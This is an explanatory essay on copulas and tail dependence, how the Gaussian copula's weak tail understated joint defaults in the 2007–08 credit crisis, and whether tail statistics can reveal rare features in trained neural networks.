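The *Gaussian copula* is the copula of two normal variables with correlation ρ. To sample from it, draw a pair of such variables and convert each to its rank. In symbols,

C(u, v) = Φ_ρ(Φ⁻¹(u), Φ⁻¹(v))

where Φ is the distribution function of a standard normal variable and Φ_ρ is the joint distribution function of two of them with correlation ρ. The ranks can then be converted to any other distributions, so variables with a Gaussian copula need not be normal themselves.

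The *Gumbel copula* has the formula

C(u, v) = exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ))

with θ at least 1. At θ = 1 the variables are independent, and as θ grows their ranks come closer to being equal. The copula is asymmetric, with high values tied together more tightly than low ones.

The *Student t copula* starts from two normal variables with correlation ρ and divides both by the same random number. This divisor is the square root of the average of ν squared standard normal variables, where ν is the number of *degrees of freedom*. If ν is large, the divisor is nearly always close to 1 and the copula is almost Gaussian. If ν is small, the divisor is sometimes close to zero, which makes both variables large at once.

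Donnelly and Embrechts compared 5,000 points drawn from a Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.7 with 5,000 drawn from a Gumbel copula with θ = 2, giving every variable a standard normal distribution. The linear correlation was about 0.7 in both models, and nearly everything else an analyst would usually check was also about the same. For example, Kendall's rank correlation, which measures how often two variables put a pair of cases in the same order, was about 0.5 in both.

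The models differed in the upper corner of the scatter plot. Both variables exceeded 2 at 43 Gaussian points and 70 Gumbel points, and both exceeded 3 at one Gaussian point and five Gumbel points. The difference between one and five could be luck, but the formulas give averages close to these counts. On average, about 37 Gaussian and 67 Gumbel points would exceed 2 in both variables, and 1.1 and 4.0 would exceed 3.

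The gap widens further out. The table gives the probability that Y exceeds a threshold when X does, calculated from the formulas.

| Threshold, in standard deviations | Independent | Gaussian, ρ = 0.7 | Gumbel, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 32% | 59% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 17% | 59% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8% | 59% |

### The tail-dependence coefficient

The table's percentages are values of a function that statisticians write as χ(q), the probability that Y is above its q-quantile given that X is above its own. The q-quantile is the value with rank q, so the 0.99-quantile is the value that only 1 per cent of cases exceed. The *coefficient of upper tail dependence*, χ, is the limit of this probability as q approaches 1:

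χ = lim P(Y above its q-quantile | X above its q-quantile)

The variables are *asymptotically dependent* if χ is positive and *asymptotically independent* if it is zero. A matching coefficient for the lower tail uses very small values instead. Both coefficients depend only on the copula because they use only ranks.

For the Gumbel copula, a few lines of algebra give the coefficient. Setting u and v both equal to q turns the formula into

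C(q, q) = exp(−2^(1/θ) · (−ln q)) = q^a, where a = 2^(1/θ)

so that

χ(q) = (1 − 2q + q^a) / (1 − q)

Now let q = 1 − t for a very small t. Then q^a is approximately 1 − at, the numerator is approximately (2 − a)t, and the denominator is t. The limit is

χ = 2 − 2^(1/θ)

which is 2 − √2, or about 0.59, at θ = 2. It is zero only at θ = 1, where the variables are independent.

For the Gaussian copula the coefficient is zero at any correlation below 1. Suppose X equals some large value x. Then Y is normal with mean ρx and standard deviation √(1 − ρ²), so to exceed x as well, Y must be above its own mean by

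x(1 − ρ)/√(1 − ρ²) = x√((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))

standard deviations. With ρ = 0.7 this is 0.42x. At x = 2, Y needs to be 0.84 standard deviations above its mean, which has a probability of 20 per cent. At x = 4 the probability is about 5 per cent, and at x = 10 it is about one in 75,000. The coefficient is twice the limit of this probability, because either variable may be the one at the threshold, and the limit is zero. A higher correlation slows the decline but cannot stop it: the mean of Y keeps falling further behind x while the spread of Y stays the same.

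The t copula removes that last obstacle. A very large X is evidence that the shared divisor was small, which would make Y more variable too. Given X = x, the spread of Y grows roughly in proportion to x, so the number of standard deviations that Y needs levels off. Frahm, Junker and Schmidt (2005), in *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient*, give the resulting formula:

χ = 2 · T(√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)))

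where T(z) is the probability that a Student t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom exceeds z. With ν = 4 and ρ = 0 the argument is √5, and the coefficient is 0.076. In other words, when X is extremely high there is a chance of about 8 per cent that Y is too, even though the correlation is exactly zero. Y is equally likely to be extremely low, and these opposite cases keep the correlation at zero. Raising ρ to 0.7 raises the coefficient to 0.39.

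### Why the coefficient is hard to estimate

The most direct way to estimate the probability that Y is extreme when X is extreme is to find the cases in which X exceeds a high threshold and calculate the share in which Y does too. But in 1,000 observations, only ten values of X lie above the 99th percentile. If the true conditional probability is 8 per cent, there is a 43 per cent chance that Y is extreme in none of those ten cases.

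Lowering the threshold brings in more data, which reduces random error, but the added cases are less extreme and may follow a different pattern, which would bias the estimate. The best threshold depends on the sample size and on the unknown copula. *Directional Dependence of Extreme Events* (2026) calculates it for a related measure under one particular copula. The paper's threshold runs from 0 to 1, with lower values restricting the estimate to more extreme data. The best value was about 0.23 with 100 observations and 0.10 with 1,000.

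Garcin (2021), in *Nonparametric estimator of the tail dependence coefficient*, proposes choosing the threshold that minimises the expected squared error. Such rules have not settled how to choose a threshold. André and Tawn (2025), in *Gaussian mixture copulas for flexible dependence modelling in the body and tails*, say that small changes in a threshold can change the results substantially, and that most analyses ignore this source of uncertainty.

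Estimates can also suggest tail dependence where there is none. Frahm and colleagues showed this with a mixture of two normal distributions. Each point came with probability 0.7 from a distribution centred on (0, 0) with correlation 0.5, and otherwise from one centred on (1, 1) with correlation 0.9. The true tail-dependence coefficient is zero, as it is for any finite mixture of this kind. Yet a sample of 2,000 points looked much like a sample from a Gumbel copula with a coefficient of 0.64, and the estimates for the two samples were nearly the same at every threshold.

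They also ran a larger simulation, with 1,000 samples at each of several sample sizes. One source was a generalised hyperbolic distribution, which resembles a normal distribution with heavier tails and has a true coefficient of zero. Another was a t distribution with a coefficient of 0.44. Both had a Kendall's rank correlation of one third. The table shows the average estimate from each of six methods.

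| Method | True value 0, 250 points | True value 0, 5,000 points | True value 0.44, 5,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a t copula to all the data | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Assume an elliptical distribution | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Fit a Clayton copula to the tail | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Count joint extremes | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Logarithmic variant of the count | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Assume an extreme-value copula | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

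(The Clayton copula is another standard family, with dependence in its lower tail, so the researchers applied it to reversed data.)

Every method found substantial tail dependence where there was none. With twenty times as much data, the counting method improved only slowly, and the method in the bottom row became no more accurate. That method's estimates did become more consistent. Across samples of 5,000, their standard deviation was 0.010, and their average error was 34 times as large. An analyst who looked only at the standard error would have been confident in a badly wrong answer. The t copula fit did no better with more data because a t copula has a positive tail dependence coefficient for any finite number of degrees of freedom, even when the data have no tail dependence.

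Analysts can also miss tail dependence that is present. Frahm and colleagues drew 3,000 points from a Gumbel copula with θ = 2 and gave the variables heavy-tailed distributions. When they converted the values to ranks by fitting normal distributions, most of the visible tail dependence disappeared. Ranks taken directly from the data preserved it. The researchers recommend using such ranks, applying several estimators, and testing for tail independence before estimating anything.

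Telling the two classes apart remains difficult. *Log-Laplace Nuggets for Fully Bayesian Fitting of Spatial Extremes Models* (2026) calls it a central challenge in the study of spatial extremes, such as storms that hit several places at once, and warns that choosing the wrong class can lead to serious under- or overestimates of joint risk. *Self-thresholding angular-radial models of extremal dependence* (2026) avoids a firm choice by introducing a model that assigns a probability to each class. This reports the uncertainty more honestly, but the probabilities still depend on the model and on prior assumptions about it.

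### Limits and finite thresholds

Many of the false positives above arise because the coefficient χ is a limit, while χ(q) can be estimated only at thresholds that some observations exceed. Two variables can be strongly dependent at all of those thresholds and still have a coefficient of zero. For example, under a Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.7, the probability that one variable is more than two standard deviations above its mean, given that the other is, is 32 per cent. That is about 14 times the probability for independent variables.

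Donnelly and Embrechts argue that the Gaussian copula's asymptotic independence matters in practice. In their 5,000 points, the Gaussian copula already produces far fewer joint extremes than the Gumbel copula at three standard deviations. But the term "asymptotically independent" is misleading if it suggests that the variables are close to independent. The danger of assuming a Gaussian copula, as lenders and investors did when pricing credit, is that joint extremes become too rare in the model as the threshold rises.

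A second coefficient describes how quickly they become rare. For many copulas, the probability that both variables exceed their q-quantiles shrinks approximately like

(1 − q)^(1/η)

where η is the *residual tail dependence coefficient*. Independent variables have η = 1/2. If an event of each kind becomes ten times rarer, the joint event becomes 100 times rarer. Asymptotic dependence requires η = 1, and the joint event then becomes only about ten times rarer. *Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence* (2014) notes that for the normal distribution 2η − 1 equals the correlation. So ρ = 0.7 gives η = 0.85, and the joint event becomes roughly 15 times rarer.

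Even χ and η together do not determine how strong the dependence is at a particular threshold. In *A sub-asymptotic model for bivariate threshold exceedances*, Lescart, Kiriliouk and Naveau (2026) plot three simulated samples with χ = 0 and the same η, and the dependence between large values looks weak in one, moderate in another and strong in the third. Their model, which they apply to extreme rainfall in Belgium, has parameters that change the dependence at finite thresholds without changing either limit. Simulations with Gaussian dependence in *Exceedance-based nonlinear regression of tail dependence* (2018) also showed that convergence can be slow, so a sample may not reach thresholds high enough for the limits to be a good guide.

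André and Tawn exploit this gap between the limit and the observable range. They fit a mixture of normal distributions to the whole dataset, without choosing a threshold. At any given q, such a mixture can bring χ(q) as close to 1 as needed to match the data, even if its limit is zero. The drawback is that all the data, most of them ordinary, influence the fit in the tail.

Pfeifer's lognormal example shows how little the limit can matter. In his copula, X is in its top 0.6 per cent exactly when Y is in its own, so χ(q) is 1 at q = 0.994. But the order is reversed within that group, so the highest values of X and Y never coincide. χ(q) is therefore zero from q = 0.997 upwards, which makes the coefficient zero. Pfeifer then changed the copula so that the top 0.05 per cent of each variable had matching ranks, which raised the coefficient to 1.

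He took two losses, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for its logarithm, and calculated the combined loss that would be exceeded once in 200 cases. It was 19.0 with a coefficient of 0 and 18.5 with a coefficient of 1. Both are higher than 15.9, the sum of the separate one-in-200 losses, so both versions concentrate risk. The version with the higher coefficient is slightly safer at this level. An analyst studying one-in-200 events needs to know how the variables behave together around the 99.5th percentile, and the limiting coefficient may give no useful information about that.

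## What went wrong when credit markets relied on the Gaussian copula?

In the early 2000s, banks and rating agencies used the Gaussian copula to estimate how many borrowers might default together. In 2007 and 2008, many American mortgage borrowers defaulted together, and securities built on their loans lost far more than the models had allowed for. These borrowers all depended on house prices. Their shared dependence hardly showed while prices rose, but it led many of them to default once prices fell, much as a dormant feature can determine a model's behaviour after a distribution shift.

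### Pools and tranches

A *collateralised debt obligation* (CDO) is a security backed by a pool of bonds or loans. Its creator divides the claims on the pool into *tranches*, which bear losses in a fixed order. The *equity* tranche takes the first losses, the *mezzanine* tranche the next, and the *senior* tranche loses money only after the other two are used up. In Donnelly and Embrechts's typical structure, equity makes up 5 per cent of the pool, mezzanine 15 per cent and senior 80 per cent. If lenders recover nothing from defaulted loans, more than a fifth of the pool has to default before the senior tranche loses anything. A pool of BBB quality could therefore produce a senior tranche with the top rating, AAA.

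The expected number of defaults isn't enough to value a tranche. Donnelly and Embrechts illustrate this with a pool of 125 bonds, in which the equity tranche bears the first three defaults, the mezzanine tranche the next three and the senior tranche the three after that. A higher correlation makes it more likely that either many bonds default or hardly any do, so the expected loss falls on the equity tranche and rises on the senior tranche. The expected loss on the mezzanine tranche rose with correlation when each bond had a 1 per cent chance of default, but fell when the chance was 4 per cent.

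### Li's model of default times

David X. Li, who had trained as an actuary and statistician, treated a default like a death in *On Default Correlation* (2000) and modelled the time until it happened. MacKenzie and Spears (2013), in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*, trace his idea to actuaries who had used copulas to price annuities for married couples, because the death of one spouse raises the other's risk of dying.

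If T_i is the time until borrower i defaults and F_i is its distribution function, the model is

P(T₁ ≤ t₁, …, T_d ≤ t_d) = C(F₁(t₁), …, F_d(t_d))

The analyst first estimates each F_i separately, usually from the market price of the borrower's debt, and then picks a copula C to join them. Li acknowledged that the choice of copula has no unique solution, and he used the Gaussian copula in his examples. He showed that CreditMetrics, a widely used J.P. Morgan system, already relied on it implicitly, and he took his correlations from that system's estimates of how companies' asset values move together.

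### A factor that barely shows in calm years

Banks usually simplified the model by assuming that all the correlation came from one source. In this *one-factor* form, borrower i has an asset value

Z_i = √ρ·Z + √(1 − ρ)·ε_i

where Z is a market factor common to all borrowers, ε_i is specific to borrower i, and all of these are independent standard normal variables. The correlation between any two borrowers' asset values is ρ. A borrower defaults if Z_i falls below a threshold, which is −2.05 for a default probability of 2 per cent a year.

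Once we know that Z has the value z, defaults are independent of each other, and each borrower defaults with probability

p(z) = Φ((−2.05 − √ρ·z) / √(1 − ρ))

In a severe downturn, with z = −3, the expression in the outer brackets is −1.16 if ρ = 0.1. This gives each bond a default probability of 12 per cent, or about 15 expected defaults among 125 such bonds. If ρ = 0.3, the expression is −0.49, which gives a probability of 31 per cent and about 39 expected defaults. The table shows the expected number of defaults at other values of z.

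| Market factor z | Expected defaults, ρ = 0.1 | Expected defaults, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| −1 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| −2 | 8.4 | 15.8 |
| −3 | 15.3 | 39.0 |
| Average over all values | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The more dangerous pool has fewer defaults in good years. It averages the same number of defaults as the safer pool only because of rare bad years, and the factor falls below −3 in about one year in 740.

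An analyst also would not see the correlation by watching the bonds in good years. The covariance between two defaults equals the variance of p(Z) from year to year. If Z stays the same, that variance is zero and defaults look independent, whatever ρ is. Even if Z moves between 0 and 1, the expected number of defaults changes by only about one in either pool, which is less than the random variation in a single year's count when Z is 0.

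### Tranches that implied different correlations

In 2003 and 2004, banks created standard CDOs based on fixed lists of companies, such as 125 in North America, and traders could buy and sell the tranches at visible prices. Traders began running the model backwards to find the ρ that reproduced each tranche's price. This *implied correlation* is supposed to be a property of the pool, so it should have been the same for every tranche. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *A device for being able to book P&L*, report that it never was. The safest tranche always needed a higher correlation than the mezzanine ones, a pattern that traders called the correlation skew.

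A copula with too little dependence in its tail would produce such disagreements. Oldrich Vasicek, who developed an early version of the one-factor model, showed that in a very large pool the share of loans that default, L, exceeds x with probability

P(L > x) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ)·Φ⁻¹(x)) / √ρ)

With p = 2 per cent and ρ = 0.1, the Gaussian copula gives a one in 28,000 chance that more than a fifth of the pool defaults. A t copula with four degrees of freedom and the same p and ρ gives one in 60. An analyst who matched that figure with the Gaussian model would conclude that ρ was 0.45. The t copula also gives an 11.6 per cent chance that more than 5 per cent of the pool defaults, which the Gaussian copula cannot match because it never gives more than 10.9 per cent, whatever the value of ρ.

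Market prices also depend on how much investors demand for bearing risk, so the skew alone could not show what was wrong with the model. It was still good evidence that a single correlation number did not describe the pool.

Mezzanine tranches caused a further problem, because two correlations could fit the same price. With p = 2 per cent, for example, the formula above gives a 10.8 per cent chance that more than 5 per cent of the pool defaults, whether ρ is 0.3 or 0.42. A team at J.P. Morgan solved this with *base correlation*, which replaces a tranche covering, say, losses from 6 to 9 per cent with two covering 0 to 6 and 0 to 9 per cent. The expected loss on a tranche that starts at zero always falls as ρ rises, so at most one correlation can fit.

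The revised model usually matched market prices exactly, but only by using a different correlation at each level of loss, so an exact fit was no evidence that the model was right. A modeller whom MacKenzie and Spears interviewed before the crisis agreed with critics who called the model "an elaborate interpolation".

### The hedges that failed in May 2005

In a popular trade on these standard tranches, hedge funds sold insurance against losses on the equity tranche, which paid well, and bought insurance on the mezzanine tranche as a hedge. They used the Gaussian copula to set the ratio between the two positions so that, if the companies' perceived risk changed uniformly, gains on one would offset losses on the other.

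On 5 May 2005 the rating agency Standard & Poor's downgraded General Motors and Ford to junk. The downgrades raised the risk of isolated defaults, which threaten the equity tranche, but did not much affect fears of a general downturn. According to MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees, one large fund then seems to have closed its position, and others followed. Insurance on the equity tranche became more expensive while insurance on the mezzanine tranche became cheaper, so the funds lost on both sides of the trade.

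The hedge ratio is a derivative taken with the correlation held fixed, so, like a gradient score for a feature, it does not measure what happens when something else changes too. One interviewee insisted that traders understood this and that no one was "that stupid" that they would rely on the ratio alone. Still, on some days no correlation made the market-standard models reproduce the prices. The *Wall Street Journal* covered the losses and the model's limits on its front page two years before the larger crisis.

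### The losses of 2007 and 2008

The banks' specialists in corporate CDOs, who used the most elaborate versions of the model, sometimes lost a billion dollars, which a global bank can survive. The ruinous losses came from CDOs that held mezzanine tranches of securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit. These CDOs belonged to a broader class, CDOs of asset-backed securities, on which Citigroup lost $34 billion, the insurer AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion.

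Rating agencies assessed these products in two steps. One group rated the mortgage securities, and another rated the CDO using much the same method as for company debt. In November 2001, Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3 between securities from the same sector, the figure it also used for companies in the same industry.

The one-factor model itself shows why that was probably far too low. In a large pool of mortgages, individual misfortunes such as illness or a lost job average out, leaving only the common factor. With p = 2 per cent and ρ = 0.1, a tranche that starts to lose money when 5 per cent of its mortgages default will do so whenever Z is below −1.56, as will the same tranche of every other large pool that depends on the same Z. The tranches therefore always fail together, even though the mortgages are only weakly correlated. Real pools differed in region and quality,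 so their tranches would not have matched perfectly, but combining them offered much less diversification than combining the debts of separate companies.

### Three errors, and what a better copula would have fixed

The first error was to use a copula without tail dependence. Another copula could have fixed this. Donnelly and Embrechts believe that many companies would have avoided AAA senior tranches if they had tested the prices with a Gumbel, Clayton or t copula.

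The second error was to estimate parameters from a calm period. Records of subprime mortgage securities began only in the 1990s and covered years of almost continuously rising house prices and one fairly mild recession. For example, suppose the true values are p = 2 per cent and ρ = 0.3, but Z was +0.5 in every year on record. Only 0.27 per cent of bonds would have defaulted each year, or about one in a pool of 125 every three years. An analyst who took that as the default probability and guessed a correlation of 0.1 would expect about three defaults in the pool at Z = −3, when the true figure is 39.

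The next table gives the chance that more than a fifth of a very large pool defaults in a year. In this example, the Gaussian figure in the top row is the true one.

| Default probability | Correlation | Gaussian copula | t copula, 4 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 41 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 1 in 28,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 0.27% | 0.1 | 1 in 5.6 billion | 1 in 590 |

An analyst using the Gaussian copula with the right parameters would have had ample warning here. A t copula with the calm-period parameters would have made the mistake much less severe, but it would still have understated the risk by a factor of four. Its four degrees of freedom are also a guess, which calm data would not have helped the analyst to make.

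The third error was having no explicit model of what causes defaults. The equations do not connect the factor Z, often read as "the state of the economy", to house prices, interest rates or unemployment. An analyst can set Z to −3 but cannot use the model to work out how a 20 per cent fall in house prices would affect defaults. Donnelly and Embrechts call the lack of macroeconomic modelling and stress-testing of the American housing market a major contributor to the crisis. Choosing a different copula would not have solved this problem, because a copula describes only how defaults occur together.

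AIG's case shows how much a model of defaults alone could omit. AIG had sold insurance on the safest tranches of CDOs, and in 2006 it called the likelihood of having to pay "remote", even in a severe recession. As late as March 2009, its regulator reported that defaults had caused no losses on those tranches. But as the tranches' market value fell, AIG's contracts required it to hand over cash as security. It needed a government rescue in mid-September 2008, and by the end of that month it had posted $32.8 billion on its credit insurance.

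### The dispute over blame

The best-known account of the crisis's mathematics is *The formula that killed Wall Street*, a *Wired* article in which Salmon (2009) argued that Li's formula was instrumental in the losses. On his account, the model derived correlations from the prices of credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default. The swaps had existed for less than a decade, during which house prices soared, so the correlations came out too low.

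Some of Salmon's account is wrong. Li did not derive his correlations from swap prices, and MacKenzie and Spears found that the rating agencies set their correlations for mortgage securities largely by judgement. But Salmon was right about the danger of relying on data from calm years, which distorted the agencies' default probabilities. His article is also less hostile to Li than its title suggests. It quotes Kai Gilkes, a credit analyst who had worked at rating agencies for ten years, as saying that "Li can't be blamed". It also describes warnings that banks ignored, including those of the Stanford economist Darrell Duffie, who told them that the model was unsuitable for valuation or risk management.

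Paul Embrechts pointed out the Gaussian copula's lack of tail dependence in a talk in March 1999. But he and Donnelly reject the idea that one man or one model caused the crisis, and they put more weight on incentives. Lenders who sold their loans on had less reason to check whether borrowers could repay, and rating agencies advised clients on how to design securities that the agencies then rated.

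MacKenzie and Spears's main contribution is to explain why experts kept using the model if they knew about its flaws. They drew on 114 interviews with market participants, 29 of them with modellers. Before the crisis, five modellers gave their views on the model, and only the most junior came close to defending it. This is a small sample, but hindsight cannot have shaped their answers.

Their main explanation is that the model had become part of how banks ran their business. Traders wanted the expected profit from a ten-year contract to count towards their bonus in the year they made the trade. Accountants allowed this if the valuation came from a market-standard model, and risk controllers used the same kind of model to judge whether a trade was properly hedged. A trader with a better model might have lost money for years while everyone else set prices with the old one. A team at J.P. Morgan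 developed base correlation, but the bank began using it for its valuations only about a year later, because the rest of the market had adopted it.

MacKenzie and Spears conclude that three things mattered far more than Li's copula: the separation between the agencies' two rating groups, default probabilities taken from good years, and the treatment of mortgage CDOs like corporate ones. This fits the calculations above, in which the parameters do at least as much damage as the copula. It also explains why the warnings had so little effect, which Salmon's account of overconfident bankers and the observation that experts knew better only partly explain.

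### Detecting a hidden common cause

The correlation shows only when the common factor moves, so adding more calm years to the record would not have revealed it. A shorter record from a place or period in which house prices fell would have been more informative. Similarly, a few inputs on which a rare feature varies can reveal more about its effect on a trained model than many inputs on which it stays the same.

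Inconsistent estimates can reveal a problem even without such data. The tranches gave different correlations for the same pool, which showed that the model was missing something but didn't identify house prices as the missing factor. Analysts can run a similar check in other settings by estimating one quantity from different parts of a distribution. The check fails if they then give each part its own parameter, as base correlation did.

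Detection becomes harder when people select assets using the model that is supposed to measure their risk. Two of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding securities that would still qualify for large AAA tranches. Investors usually demand higher yields from securities they consider risky, so these programs favoured securities whose risks the rating models missed. The resulting pools were more dangerous than a random selection of assets with the same ratings.

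The most direct test was to name a possible cause, in this case house prices, and calculate what would happen if it changed. Salmon reports that bankers knew their models were highly sensitive to house prices, and Gilkes told him that the agencies would never have rated a single mortgage CDO if they had allowed for a fall in those prices. With a neural network, an analyst may have to discover that the relevant feature exists before anyone can propose this test.

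## Can tail statistics be applied to the features and outputs of learned models?

An analyst who does not know which feature to test could record all of a network's features on many inputs and look for those that are high when some output is high. Correlation might miss a feature that matters only at its highest values, because few inputs produce those values. Estimating a conditional probability like the one that defines tail dependence could reveal it.

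### A tail score for features

Let A be a feature's activation and S the score that the model gives to an output, such as the logit for "yes". The feature's *tail score* at q is

T(q) = P(S above its q-quantile | A above its own q-quantile)

If the feature and the output are unrelated, the tail score is 1 − q, or 1 per cent at q = 0.99.

The table gives invented counts for two features, F and G, on 1,000 inputs. F, G and the output score each take the values 0, 1 and 3, and each equals 3 on ten inputs, its top 1 per cent.

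| Activation | Output 0 | Output 1 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = 0 | 400 | 90 | 5 |
| F = 1 | 90 | 400 | 5 |
| F = 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| G = 0 | 247 | 247 | 1 |
| G = 1 | 247 | 247 | 1 |
| G = 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

F equals the output on 800 inputs, and their correlation is 0.50. G can't be used to predict whether an ordinary output is 0 or 1, and its correlation with the output is 0.16. But the output is high on eight of the ten inputs where G is high, and on none of those where F is high. At q = 0.99, the tail score is 80 per cent for G and zero for F.

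A large network has many features, and with only ten inputs some will score high by luck. Among 100,000 features unrelated to the output, about eight would reach a tail score of 30 per cent or more in a sample like this, so an analyst would have to check the highest scorers on fresh inputs.

### What researchers have measured so far

No published study appears to examine tail dependence between a trained network's features and its outputs. The closest work uses copulas without looking at the tails. In *A copula-based visualization technique for a neural network*, Kubo, Komori and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to classify irises into three species from four measurements. They converted the values of its inputs, hidden units and outputs to ranks and calculated Kendall's rank correlation between layers. They then scored each of the 144 paths through the hidden layers by how differently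 it related to the three species. The two petal measurements came out as most important, which agreed with importance scores from another kind of model. But Kendall's correlation compares all pairs of cases, so it mostly reflects ordinary cases.

*Functional Network* (2022) uses the ordinary correlation between hidden neurons to map which ones are connected. *Dependence between Bayesian neural network units* (2021) is closer to tail statistics, but it covers networks with random weights, not trained ones. It proves that, under its assumptions, Kendall's correlation between hidden units is zero, and that when one unit is very high, the chance that the others are all at least zero stays above a fixed level. This is a much weaker property than tail dependence, which requires the chance that another unit is also very high to stay above zero.

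Two other methods use neural networks to study joint extremes in data, but do not inspect what a trained network has learned. *COMET Flows* (McDonald, Tan and Luo, 2022) presents a network that generates data with realistic joint extremes, with climate records as one application. *Neural Likelihoods via Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Chilinski and Silva, 2018) trains networks to estimate tail probabilities directly.

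### Which dormant features a tail score would find

One of the logits used earlier to illustrate dormant features was a + 10b, where b is 1 on one input in 10,000. The correlation between b and this logit is only 0.10, but b's tail score at q = 0.9999 is 1, because the logit is in its top 1 in 10,000 values exactly when b is present. Ranking features by tail score would therefore put b first, provided that the sample contained b.

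Tail statistics do not single out the other kinds of feature. Redundant features that always agree get the same tail score, so the score cannot show which one would determine the output if they disagreed. On familiar data, a suppressed feature whose effect something else cancels is unrelated to the output, even in the tail, and so is a feature that the model does not use.

A high tail score also does not show that the feature causes the output. Another feature that always appeared together with b but had no weight in the logit would score 1 too. Ablation could distinguish the two, so the tail score is better used to choose candidates for ablation than to replace it.

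### Shortcuts come apart instead of joining

Variables with tail dependence can look unrelated until both become extreme, whereas a shortcut agrees with the core feature on ordinary data and diverges from it later. Gregory Lewis's *Why the tails come apart* (2014) describes a pattern closer to the shortcut's. Height correlates with success at basketball, but thousands of American men who are taller than the average NBA player do not play in the league. Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* gives the example of arm and grip strength, which are strongly correlated, although the person with the strongest arm does not have the strongest grip.

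Lewis explains this with a model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and normally distributed. Suppose that ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence and about 500 are three above. Roughly 11 of the 500 will also be two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, while there is only a one in five chance of finding even one such person among the ten. The richest person therefore probably comes from the larger group. (Lewis also writes that an R² of 0.5 turns a score of +4 on one variable into an expected +2 on the other. That is true of a correlation of 0.5. An R² of 0.5 gives about +2.8.)

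The same arithmetic applies to a shortcut and a core feature if both are normally distributed. With a correlation of 0.9, an input one standard deviation above average on the shortcut has a 41 per cent chance of being at least as high on the core feature. At four standard deviations, the chance is 18 per cent. Selecting inputs for extreme values of the shortcut therefore makes the core feature more likely to be less extreme than the shortcut, even though the underlying distribution has not changed.

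This pattern does not always hold. Lewis attributes it to the elliptical shape of a typical scatter plot, but the t distribution is also elliptical and has tail dependence. In a sample of 1,000 from a Gumbel copula with θ = 2, the case with the highest X also has the highest Y half the time. Under a Gaussian copula, that chance falls towards zero as the sample grows.

Many shortcuts also fail when a regime change produces inputs that lie outside the old distribution but not in its tail. A waterbird photographed on land, for example, is an ordinary bird against an ordinary background, and only the combination is unusual. Extreme-value methods extrapolate from the large values of a quantity in a sample to still larger values of that quantity, so if the training data contain no mismatched images, raising q never leads to one.

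### Latents that are usually zero

SAE latents pose a further problem because they are exactly zero on most inputs, and Sklar's theorem guarantees a unique copula only for continuous variables. Suppose a latent is active on 1 per cent of inputs. The other 99 per cent are tied at zero, and the data do not determine their ranking. If we break the ties at random, the latent looks unrelated to the output on those inputs, but if we order them by their output scores, it looks perfectly related, and both copulas fit the data equally well.

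The choice affects measures computed from the whole copula, but not the tail score at q = 0.99 or above, which uses only inputs where the latent is active. The tail score is difficult to use because such inputs can be scarce. If a latent is active on one input in 10,000, it takes about a million inputs to get 100 active cases.

A developer can run a network on any input, whereas a market analyst could not make house prices fall to see how borrowers would react. For the rare feature b, a single input with b = 1 reveals the large weight. But the developer has to know what to put in the input. Setting an internal feature directly avoids that problem but can mislead. Che and Li, for example, found a latent that changed a model's behaviour only at values far above its natural ones.

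### A tail filter that does not measure tails

A method can use the language of tail dependence without measuring it. Aich, Murshed and colleagues (2025), in *A Copula Based Supervised Filter for Feature Selection*, rank health measurements by what they call upper-tail dependence with a diagnosis of diabetes. They calculate Kendall's rank correlation τ between each measurement and the diagnosis, then convert it with the formulas for a Gumbel copula:

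θ = 1/(1 − τ), λ = 2 − 2^(1/θ) = 2 − 2^(1−τ)

Measurements with a zero or negative τ get a score of zero. For the rest, the score λ rises with τ, so it gives the same ranking. It would equal the tail-dependence coefficient if the data followed a Gumbel copula, but the calculation includes no test of whether they do. Data from a Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.7 would get a score of about 0.58, although their true coefficient is zero.

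The formula ranks F and G in the wrong order on the invented table. Kendall's correlation, adjusted for ties, is 0.60 for F and 0.03 for G. The formula therefore gives F a score of 0.68 and G a score of 0.04, but their measured tail scores are 0 and 0.80.

A yes-or-no diagnosis also has no meaningful extreme values. Aich and colleagues acknowledge that their score is a transformation of Kendall's correlation and do not claim to estimate tail probabilities. The score works reasonably well as a filter. In a survey of 253,680 Americans, it selected ten of 21 measurements. Models using those ten predicted diabetes better than models using the measurements chosen by two standard filters, and about as well as models using those chosen by a third. This is evidence that Kendall's correlation is useful for choosing measurements, but not that extreme values matter.

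### Finding the combinations that are most extreme together

Talento, Richards and colleagues (2025) use only the extreme cases in *Canonical Tail Dependence for Soft Extremal Clustering of Multichannel Brain Signals*. They wanted to know which electrodes on a newborn's scalp account for very strong signals occurring in two brain regions at the same moment. Their method takes one weighted sum of the signals from each region and chooses the weights that make the extreme values of the two sums as dependent as possible.

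It starts by putting all signals on a common heavy-tailed scale and keeping only the time blocks in which their combined size exceeds a high threshold. For each pair of signals, it averages the product of their values in those blocks, after dividing both by the combined size. The averages form a matrix Γ, which serves as a correlation matrix for extremes. If Γ_XX and Γ_YY are the parts of the matrix within each region and Γ_XY and Γ_YX the parts between them, the squared dependence of the best pair of sums is the largest eigenvalue of

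Γ_XX⁻¹ Γ_XY Γ_YY⁻¹ Γ_YX

and the eigenvectors lead to the weights. In a simulation this took about half a second, against 41 seconds for a direct numerical search, and was more accurate.

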